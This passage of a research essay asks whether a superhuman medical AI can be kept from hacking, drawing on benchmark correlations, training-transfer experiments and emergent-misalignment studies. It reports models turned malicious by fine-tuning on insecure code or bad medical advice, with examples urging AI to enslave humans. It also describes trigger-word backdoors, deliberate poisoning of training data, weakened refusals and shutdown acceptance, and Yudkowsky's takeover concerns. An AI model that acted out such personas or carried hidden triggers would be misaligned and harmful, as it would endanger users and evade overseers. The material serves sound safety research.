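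This only partly fits the division between shared procedures and separate facts. Ruis and colleagues limit their finding to procedures within the same type of mathematical problem. A forum post about slopes helped with other slope problems, but they did not test whether it helped with a different kind of task, such as diagnosis. Their best hint of sharing across tasks is that code was over-represented among the most influential documents for all the reasoning tasks. They ask whether models might learn several tasks at once from code. If so, leaving code out of a medical model's pretraining to keep it from hacking might also make it worse at reasoning about patients.

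Procedural data consists of sequences that a simple algorithm generates, so it contains no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes language models that trained on such data and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Training on procedural data first improved the later training in several domains. This is more direct evidence of sharing than the influence estimates, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect.

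The earlier study *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular types of procedural data improved particular algorithmic skills. This suggests that fields share a collection of routines and may not all depend on a single faculty of reasoning. Medicine and hacking could then share some routines but not others.

### One large component in the test scores

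AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests in 1904. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings of the same models on about 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, which is not much lower.

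Principal component analysis summarises such a table of scores. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. If ten tests were uncorrelated, each of the ten sums, called components, would account for about a tenth of the variation. To decide which components reflect real patterns rather than chance, analysts compare their sizes with those from random data of the same shape.

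Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to a collection of 39 benchmarks, leaving out those from before 2023. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics test to 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science questions, so it behaves like a measure of general capability. The second component is borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tests of operating a computer or playing a factory-building game, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

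Other analyses find a larger first component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The first component held 90.0% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% typically in human mental tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests of paid professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a similar method that looks for hidden variables behind the scores, and found one factor across 156 models.

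| Analysis | Models and tests | First component or factor | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 79.4% | about 7.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% | none above chance |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, tests from 2023 on | about half | borderline, no percentage given |

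The share of variance that the first component explains depends heavily on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's collection is the most varied, with tests of computer-aided design, video and games, and its first component explains the smallest share. Krakauer's five tests all ask for a short written answer or a short program, so the correlation between their scores is less surprising. A medical test and a hacking test probably differ more than those five do from one another. The benchmarks with most of the weight in Epoch AI's first component include no tests of diagnosis or hacking, so the link between those two abilities is an inference from other pairs of abilities.

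Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it describes as a single "general capability" scale. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), links tests through models that have taken several of them, much as a student who sat two exams helps show which was harder. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, though some of that agreement is automatic because the index includes them.

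Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own domain. Developers wanted most of the models behind these statistics to be good at many things, so the statistics are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer wanted something else.

### A one-factor example with invented numbers

The simplest model of coupling has one hidden variable, general ability, behind every score:

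score = loading × general ability + residual

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on general ability. The residual is the part of a score specific to that model on that test, such as a gain from extra medical training data. If we measure every score and general ability in standard deviations from the average, and assume that the residuals are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

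If medicine had an invented loading of 0.9 and cyber, meaning skill at attacking computer systems, had one of 0.8, their correlation would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. These loadings are realistic, since all ten benchmarks in the 156-model analysis had loadings above 0.76, and the correlation is close to Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73. In a principal component analysis of just these two tests, the first component would account for (1 + 0.72) / 2, or 86%, of the variation.

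Suppose we know only that a model is one standard deviation above average in medicine. Its expected general ability is 0.9 standard deviations above average, so its expected cyber score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 above average. The standard deviation around that expectation is the square root of 1 − 0.72², or about 0.69. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 15% of such models are below average in cyber, so a good medical model with poor hacking skills would not be very unusual. For a model three standard deviations above average in medicine, the expected cyber score is 2.16, and only about one such model in a thousand would be below average. The statistical case against a superhuman but harmless medical model is that the better a model is at medicine, the less likely it is to be poor at hacking.

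But these figures describe models picked from the existing population. A developer building a medical model can choose how to reach the same score. Suppose the model starts with a general ability one standard deviation above average, which puts its expected scores at 0.9 in medicine and 0.8 in cyber. If medical training could raise the medical score to 3 and change nothing else, the expected cyber score would stay at 0.8. If the developer raised only general ability, that ability would need to reach 3.33, and the expected cyber score would rise to 2.67.

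The medical score is the same in both cases, but the cyber scores differ by nearly two standard deviations. We cannot tell from a correlation which route is available. A model that took the purely medical route would have a residual of 2.1 on a test where residuals typically vary by about 0.44, so hardly any existing model would look like that. Such models may be rare because they are very hard to build or because nobody has tried. The answer depends partly on how far training in one domain spreads to others.

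### Red cars and blue cars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems cannot be limited to medicine. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, now in a later edition from MIRI, lists reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. The eighth is that no one can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because "all red-car-driving algorithms generalize to the capability to drive blue cars".

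Yudkowsky's argument starts from how machine learning works. Training searches for an algorithm that solves the problems the developer cares about, and it tends to find the algorithms that work best and are easiest to reach. These algorithms use a problem's structure instead of storing an answer for each case. For example, an algorithm that has learned how steering, speed and distance relate will handle a car of any colour, because colour doesn't affect that relationship. Yudkowsky concludes that the best algorithms for the problems we want solved will also readily solve problems we would rather leave unsolved.

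In the next point on his list, he concludes that the builders of a powerful and safe system would have to run something that is able to do terrible harm and has been successfully designed not to. In the terms used for Microsoft's proposal, he thinks developers can limit the behaviour of a system that powerful but not its abilities. He also rejects the suggestion to use AI only for safe tasks. He argues that a task either requires powerful thinking that is not safe by itself or is too modest to stop someone else from building a dangerous system.

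The car analogy is persuasive because a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it, so someone who can drive a red car can drive a blue one. Medicine and hacking have less in common. An attacker needs to know how particular software fails, and an excellent diagnostician may know nothing about that. The argument is stronger the more two skills share, and strongest when they differ mainly in purpose. For example, working out why a bacterium resists an antibiotic takes much the same knowledge as working out how to make it resist. Limiting a system to medicine would therefore not remove closely related abilities like this one.

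AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also shows that the principle has bounds. Yudkowsky uses it as his first example, to show how quickly a machine can pass human skill at Go, but mastering Go does not enable AlphaZero to write an email. It learned to handle many positions in a few board games because its training required only that. An algorithm generalises over the structure its training tasks share, so the breadth of that structure determines how broadly it generalises. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with systems that can take enormous actions in an open world, such as destroying every advanced computer chip. He gives no argument that diagnosis requires that much breadth, and it may not.

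### Shared causes

The red-car argument predicts the correlations that Epoch AI and others have found, but so do rival explanations. One is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any table that mixes them will show high correlations. Some of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's correlation study cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age would rank in the same order on almost any test.

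Three studies have tried to remove this kind of common cause, and each found that the coupling shrank without disappearing. Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variation and the mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, but every pair of tests remained positively correlated. Zhu adjusted for release date in a larger set of models. The first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no change. Kearns controlled for the number of weights on an older leaderboard of open models, and the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. One factor had explained 72% of the common variation, but in a statistical model that accounted for size and the curved relation between ability and scores, two factors explained 41% and 36%.

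These adjustments don't account for every common cause. Two laboratories that release models on the same day may differ in money, staff and data, and the richer one can buy both medical cases and programming exercises. High scores in both fields may then mean only that the company paid for training data in both. Krakauer also points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that laboratories train with known benchmarks in mind.

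Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which abilities rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only raise everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers work on each ability separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, which were unexceptional at advanced mathematics after the company concentrated on programming agents. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that spending could also be producing improvements in other areas at no extra cost.

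A middle position comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. This fits the research on procedural data. It would also make coupling a matter of degree, since a developer could remove what is specific to hacking but not the routines it shares with diagnosis.

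Correlation across models doesn't prove that one ability needs the other, since both may have a shared cause. But this objection supports Microsoft's proposal less than it seems to. Suppose scale alone explained the whole correlation, with bigger models better at both medicine and hacking for unrelated reasons. A company that needed a very large general model for superhuman diagnosis would still get the hacking ability. Controlling for size, which is useful when measuring intelligence, would therefore leave out part of the danger here.

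A developer could keep a general model limited to one domain only if abilities rise together because developers fund each one separately, and it would have to stop funding the abilities outside that domain. Microsoft has not stopped, since it promotes its own general reasoning model for its results on a software engineering test. A company that did stop would still have to find out how much programming ability its model gains from ordinary pretraining.

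### Uneven models

Models in 2026 are further ahead or behind in some areas than in others, so the coupling between abilities is incomplete. The 2026 post *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* sorted 27 benchmarks by which models do well on them and found four rough groups, one of which put chess puzzles together with programming and office work. The post reports these groups with little confidence because some pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis to break scores into separate skills, and according to Zhu it finds eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu adds that such counts depend as much on the rule for when to stop adding factors as on the data.

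GPT-5.5 scored below the older GPT-5 on Microsoft's medical journal cases when each model worked alone, but above it with the orchestrator. The short prompt is therefore a more likely cause of the lower score than uneven ability.

Krakauer found signs that the coupling between abilities is weakening as developers build models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 on. The later group contained only four models, too few to settle the question. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and kept the old ones, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. Krakauer also reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants a knowledgeable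 model that cannot program, but the best models were already near the top of the programming test, so the test could not rank them reliably.

Zhu found better evidence of unevenness by hiding one benchmark of professional work at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on the others accounted for about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using several factors raised this to about 81%. The improvement was consistent for simple linear methods but reversed for a more flexible family of methods, which predicted less well overall. So there is some structure beyond general ability, but it adds little to what the average captures. Both approaches failed to explain roughly a fifth of the variation, which leaves room for a specialist to be unusually weak at something.

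One study of older models points to weaker links. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and others of that generation) on 1,000 American bar exam questions and 240 logic and probability puzzles, and reported limited transfer between the two. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 for the usual statistical test to distinguish it from zero, so the study could have missed even a strong link.

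Unevenness also matters less for safety than for choosing a product. These studies measure whether a model is weak relative to its rivals, but a hospital or a regulator needs to know what it can do. Under the invented loadings, a future model whose general ability is three standard deviations above today's average has an expected cyber score of 2.4. If it is worse at hacking than expected by one standard deviation of the residual (0.6), it scores 1.8, which is still better than about 96% of today's models.

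## How training in one domain spreads to others

A developer can raise a model's medical score without changing its hacking score only if the effects of medical training stay within medicine. Researchers can test this by training a model in one domain and comparing its scores on tests from other domains before and after. Any change the training causes in those other domains is called transfer. These experiments are more direct evidence of transfer than correlations between benchmarks.

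Training in one domain can change a model's abilities in another, as when practice at mathematics makes it better at programming. It can also change the model's dispositions, or what it tends to do with its abilities, such as refusing dangerous requests or lying to users. Medical training could therefore undermine an ability limit by improving skills that the developer wanted to keep low. It could also undermine a behaviour limit, which relies on the model refusing certain requests, if it weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

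### Mathematics training and other subjects

Most experiments on transfer of ability use mathematics because a program can check the answers. Developers train models on mathematics in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions, and training makes the approaches that reached the right answer more likely.

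Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same mathematics problems. Both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. For the supervised version, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions and the researchers kept the ones that ended in the right answer. For the RL version, the only guidance was a reward for a correct final answer.

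| Test | Base model | After RL on mathematics | After supervised training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

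RL on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points and the science score by 15. Supervised training also raised the science score, but it lowered the programming score by 8 points and the instruction-following score by 27. On mathematics problems, RL mostly changed the probability of logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised training also changed the probabilities of many words irrelevant to the task.

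Most of the jump in planning probably came from learning to answer questions in the expected form, since every trained version scored between 65 and 70. The jump also inflates the researchers' summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average proportional gain outside mathematics by the average proportional gain within it. They report an index of about 80% for the RL model on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, but it would be about 15% without the planning test.

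The medical score rose by only 2.6 points, perhaps because medical questions depend heavily on facts and a model cannot learn pharmacology by practising algebra. The programming gain matters more for a domain limit because it shows that training in one field can improve a skill in another field that people can misuse. However, Huan and colleagues tested the effects of training on mathematics. Microsoft's proposal depends on how training a model on diagnosis affects its programming, which they did not test.

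Other experiments with RL on mathematics found smaller effects. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that the gains carried over to mathematics tests the models had not trained on, but much less to code, science or logic. On a logic puzzle, the largest models, with 14 billion weights, got worse as training went on. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tested models with 3 and 4 billion weights. After mathematics training, their scores in general reasoning and programming stayed level or rose slightly. The level scores mostly show that the training did no damage, although the paper interprets the results as successful transfer.

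Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did, and RL models consistently transferred more. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence, but both support the same conclusion. Training in one domain can improve performance in another, and how much depends on the method, the starting model and how much the two domains share.

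### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known example of transfer at the frontier is Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially restricted to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack computer systems, and that its skills in doing so "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

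Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned security flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. They also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, taking complete control, on ten fully patched programs.

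Outside testers confirmed that the model was much better at hacking, but not why. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, called it a step up over previous frontier models and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to and given access. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing attacks from known flaws. The explanation for the improvement comes from Anthropic, and only the company knows what was in the training data. The word "explicitly" also allows for a lot of security material in the general pretraining corpus and the coding exercises.

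Still, the explanation is plausible. Fixing a memory error requires understanding how it corrupts the program, and so does exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and attacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many other benchmarks, which fits a general improvement better than secret training in hacking.

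Mythos Preview is weaker evidence about medicine. Anthropic improved a general model in several ways at once, so the case does not show what training in a single domain would do, and programming is much closer to hacking than diagnosis is. Anthropic credits improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Superhuman diagnosis would clearly need reasoning, and managing patients over weeks would also need some autonomy, but neither would need much coding ability. A medical specialist built on a base model that already programs well would still have all three.

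### From insecure code to malicious advice

Dispositions can transfer in much stranger ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write unsafe code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

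The researchers then asked open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers for harmfulness and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In some answers it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a user who complained about her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model, and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose the questions to bring out such answers, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would see one. They also caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

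Three comparison models helped to narrow down the cause. The first was trained on secure code and behaved normally. The second was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it openly, for instance to teach a security class. It also behaved normally, so the insecure code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters, because a malicious assistant would hide a flaw from someone who asked for help. The third model was trained to comply with harmful requests, and it did, but it did not become malicious in other conversations.

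The insecure-code model had the opposite pattern. It usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave terrible advice in response to innocent ones. A hospital that checked a fine-tuned model only by asking it for malicious software could therefore miss the change. Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for replies in a form resembling the training data, such as a Python string. A model trained on clinical records might likewise misbehave more in a records system than in an ordinary chat, though this extrapolates from code to medicine.

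The effect does not depend on a model first being trained as an assistant. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model with no post-training, although they could question the model only inside a piece of code, and some answers were hard to classify as malicious or merely insecure. They also produced the effect by training on number sequences instead of code. The sequences came from a model told to be evil and often included numbers such as 666 and 911.

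### Bad medical advice

Training on bad medical advice is also an effective way to cause the same change. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. One example in the *Nature* paper advises giving vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, training on these sets produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and it grew with model size in every family except Gemma.

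Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, later trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on the same medical data and asked it 168 questions from outside medicine, eight times each. It gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time. Versions trained on financial and sports data did so 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. A version trained on harmless medical advice gave no misaligned answers out of 112, but the researchers asked it different questions, so the comparison is loose.

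*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tighter comparison on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The medical data came from another group, which had Claude write innocent questions with both good and subtly harmful answers. After training on 5,400 examples of bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 19.75% of the time. After training on the same number of examples of good advice, it gave none. Before either training, the rate was 0.08%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

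OpenAI researchers found the same pattern in a much stronger model, GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car repair, with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Whatever the field, both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, and correct answers caused none. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, such as advice never to see a doctor.

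Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice. Misalignment spread again, even though the model received only a score for each answer and no examples of malicious writing to copy. They think this suggests that the model already had some representation of a malicious character, and that the rewards only had to strengthen it.

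### Why the narrow change is harder to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit that data perfectly well and still give good advice on everything else, so the spread to other domains needs an explanation. Researchers have found two parts of it. Training on independent kinds of bad advice affects some of the same mechanisms inside the models, and learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change than learning to give bad advice only about medicine.

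To look for the shared mechanism, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one corresponded to what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models restored much of their normal behaviour.

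Haseeb and Tahir found overlap in a different part of the network, the attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They ranked 368 heads by how much each one pushed the model towards misaligned answers, and three heads were in the top five for the medical, financial and sports models alike. Replacing the outputs of the medical model's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with an average of 33.5% for randomly chosen heads. The same change in the financial model reduced them from 50.7% to 12.5%. The tests used only nine questions, and the top five heads leave most of the medical model's misaligned answers unexplained.

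Soligo and colleagues, from the group behind the medical dataset, compared general and narrow misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues, they found that a model needs a smaller update to its weights to become generally misaligned than to become narrowly misaligned, and that the general solution is more stable.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let *a* be a change in the model's tendency to give harmful advice on any subject, and *b* a change that acts only on medical questions. Suppose that *b* has half as much effect for its size, because the model has a well-developed representation of a malicious character and a weaker one of a character who is malicious only about medicine. Training on bad medical advice then pushes towards

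a + 0.5 × b = 1

where 1 is the full effect on medical answers. Answers on other subjects shift by *a*. The purely narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 2, a change of size 2. The smallest solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, whose size is the square root of 0.8² + 0.4², or about 0.89. Gradient descent, the standard training method of taking small steps that reduce the error, ends at exactly this smallest solution if it starts from no change. The model would then carry 80% of the harmful change into every other subject, although the training data contained only medicine.

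A developer can stop this spread by adding a penalty for changes in other domains. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original model's. Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to suppress the spread, but a little further training without it brought the broad misalignment back. Something similar happens in the invented example, where each step of training without a penalty adds twice as much of *a* as of *b* and so adds mostly to the general tendency.

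### The price of keeping a change narrow

Kaczér and colleagues measured the downsides of such penalties. They tested a KL penalty and several alternatives while training on the bad medical advice. One alternative uses a persona vector to push the model's internal activity in an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights change less in that direction. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, for a similar reason. The last alternative adds about 5% more data, made up of safe examples from other subjects to which misaligned models assign low probability.

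| Method, on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| Persona vector | 0.17% | 29.67% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 52.47% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The second column uses harmful medical answers to measure whether the model still learns its narrow task. The KL penalty nearly stopped the spread, but it also reduced that learning by about a third, partly because the researchers applied the penalty to the same medical examples the model was learning from.

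The KL penalty could reduce scores much more on unusual tasks. In a made-up arithmetic where symbols such as the plus sign changed meaning, models scored 30% to 38% with ordinary training and 1% or less with the penalty. But on questions in Faroese, a language spoken by about 70,000 people, the penalty slightly improved the score. It seems to do the most harm when the new task contradicts what the model already does. Most of medicine does not, so a medical model might lose less performance than the arithmetic results suggest.

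Selected safe examples did best, because they stopped nearly all the spread and left the narrow learning intact. This is encouraging for supporters of domain limits, since it shows that developers can fairly easily keep a change in disposition mostly inside one field. But the remaining 1.48% is well above the untrained model's 0.08%, and the method did little to reduce incoherent answers. Kaczér and colleagues also measured the spread with only 24 general questions, so they may have missed other misbehaviour.

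### Harmless training changes behaviour too

All of these cases began with harmful data, but ordinary training can also shift a model's behaviour outside the subject it was trained on, in smaller ways. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on ordinary mathematics or programming problems, then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, following instructions and accepting shutdown.

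Supervised fine-tuning shifted these measures by 4.96 percentage points on average. The largest changes were a fall of 26 points and a rise of 18, and improvements were about as common as losses. RL on the same subjects shifted the measures by 1.53 points on average, and only 3 of 60 combinations of model and measure moved clearly beyond a five-point margin, compared with 18 for supervised training. Adding a KL penalty to supervised training also reduced the average shift on two of the models from 4.68 to 2.29 points. Stopping early would probably not have been enough, because much of the shift had happened by the time the models learned the task.

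Even a change of a few points may not be harmless, because safety was among the areas that changed most. A medical developer that relies on its general model's trained refusals to keep the product within its domain can weaken those refusals through its own fine-tuning, even when every training example is correct. The controllability tests, which cover behavior such as accepting shutdown, measure the model's stated preferences, so they are weaker evidence of how a deployed system would act than the refusal tests are.

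### What a medical fine-tune would spread

If a hospital group fine-tunes a general model on its clinical records, as Mayo Clinic and Microsoft might, and the advice in those records is good, the experiments give little reason to expect the model to turn malicious. Training on correct health advice caused no broad misalignment in GPT-4o or in the smaller Qwen models. Nobody has published the same comparison for the frontier models of late 2026. In most model families, bad data had a larger effect on more capable models, so small errors in the records may not stay harmless in frontier models.

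Clinical records contain errors, outdated treatments and occasional careless decisions, so the share of bad examples matters. According to Betley and colleagues' account of the OpenAI experiments, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, a higher share of bad examples than in any hospital's records. The threshold for medical advice may be lower, but Wang and colleagues found that flawed data written by people caused less broad misalignment than flawed data written by models. The human-written data caused it only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The researchers also reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on just 200 harmless examples. An accidental medical version of this failure therefore looks avoidable and fairly easy to repair, as long as someone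 tests the model outside medicine.

Deliberate corruption of the training data is a more serious worry. Someone who replaced much of a medical training set with subtly harmful answers could produce a model that misbehaves on other subjects too. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to misbehave this way only when a particular word appears in the request. A hospital that tested the model only on medical questions, or without that word, could easily miss the problem.

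The evidence on abilities is thinner, because none of the experiments described here tested whether training a model on diagnosis improves its hacking. Expecting a gain requires extrapolating from mathematics to clinical reasoning, and from models with 14 billion weights to models many times larger. RL on diagnosis would probably strengthen the reasoning that medicine shares with programming, but much of a medical developer's effort goes into teaching facts and clinical habits, which should help very little with hacking. A modest gain therefore seems more likely than a large one, though it could still matter in a model that already hacks well.

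The choice of training method involves a trade-off. In experiments by Huan and colleagues, RL spread ability to programming, while supervised training reduced programming ability. In experiments by Elcock and colleagues, RL mostly preserved the original model's behaviour, while supervised training disturbed it. If both patterns hold in medicine, using RL to protect the model's refusals may also strengthen the abilities those refusals are meant to block, while supervised training may weaken both the refusals and the abilities.

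Supervised training in one domain can make a model worse at others, but the model forgets too little to become narrow. After supervised training on mathematics but not programming, the Qwen model's programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, so it kept nearly three-quarters of its original score. Developers who don't want a model to have an ability have to remove it deliberately or avoid teaching it.

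## Superhuman systems built without a general model

Medical fine-tuning does not make a general model narrow, so a developer who wants a narrow system could start without a general model. DeepMind has built superhuman systems this way. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules, and AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from laboratory measurements. Whether the same approach could produce a superhuman doctor depends on how far medicine shares the features that made those tasks suitable.

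### AlphaZero and AlphaFold

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each legal move. The other is v, a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure uses both to look several moves ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way, and when a game ends with result z, training lowers

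(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The squared term moves the forecast towards the actual result, and the sum moves the network's first guess towards what the search found. The next search then starts from better guesses. DeepMind ran this cycle for about 44 million games of chess. It reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6.

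A computer can learn chess from the rules alone, because they determine which moves are legal and who has won, and it can apply them millions of times with little computation. DeepMind used one method, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go.

No simulation of protein folding is fast and accurate enough for a system to learn by practising in it, so AlphaFold's developers trained it on data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories had deposited roughly 170,000 measured structures over about five decades. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a blind prediction contest, gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while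 the next best group's was 2.8. Nobody can work out structures by hand nearly this accurately, so AlphaFold is superhuman in the way a calculator is, and laboratory experiments are a more useful comparison than human performance.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) trace the success of DeepMind's "Alpha" systems to a shared design. Developers build the structure of the field into an environment, give the system frequent automatic feedback on a well-defined objective, and check results against an authority such as a proof checker or a measured structure. A suitable task therefore needs a simulator or a large, uniform dataset, and a score that a computer can calculate. It should also be closed, meaning developers can specify every kind of input and output in advance. Belova and colleagues, who favour specialised systems, acknowledge that board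 games and formal proofs meet these requirements exceptionally well and that many open-world fields do not.

### Which parts of medicine fit

Predicting protein structure meets all of these conditions, and it is partly a medical problem because drug designers need to know the shape of their target molecule. Reading medical images nearly meets them. A mammogram, for example, has a fixed format, hospitals hold millions of them, and the answer can be one of a few grades. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey study, cites research in which AI matched or beat clinicians at diagnosis from images and other patterns.

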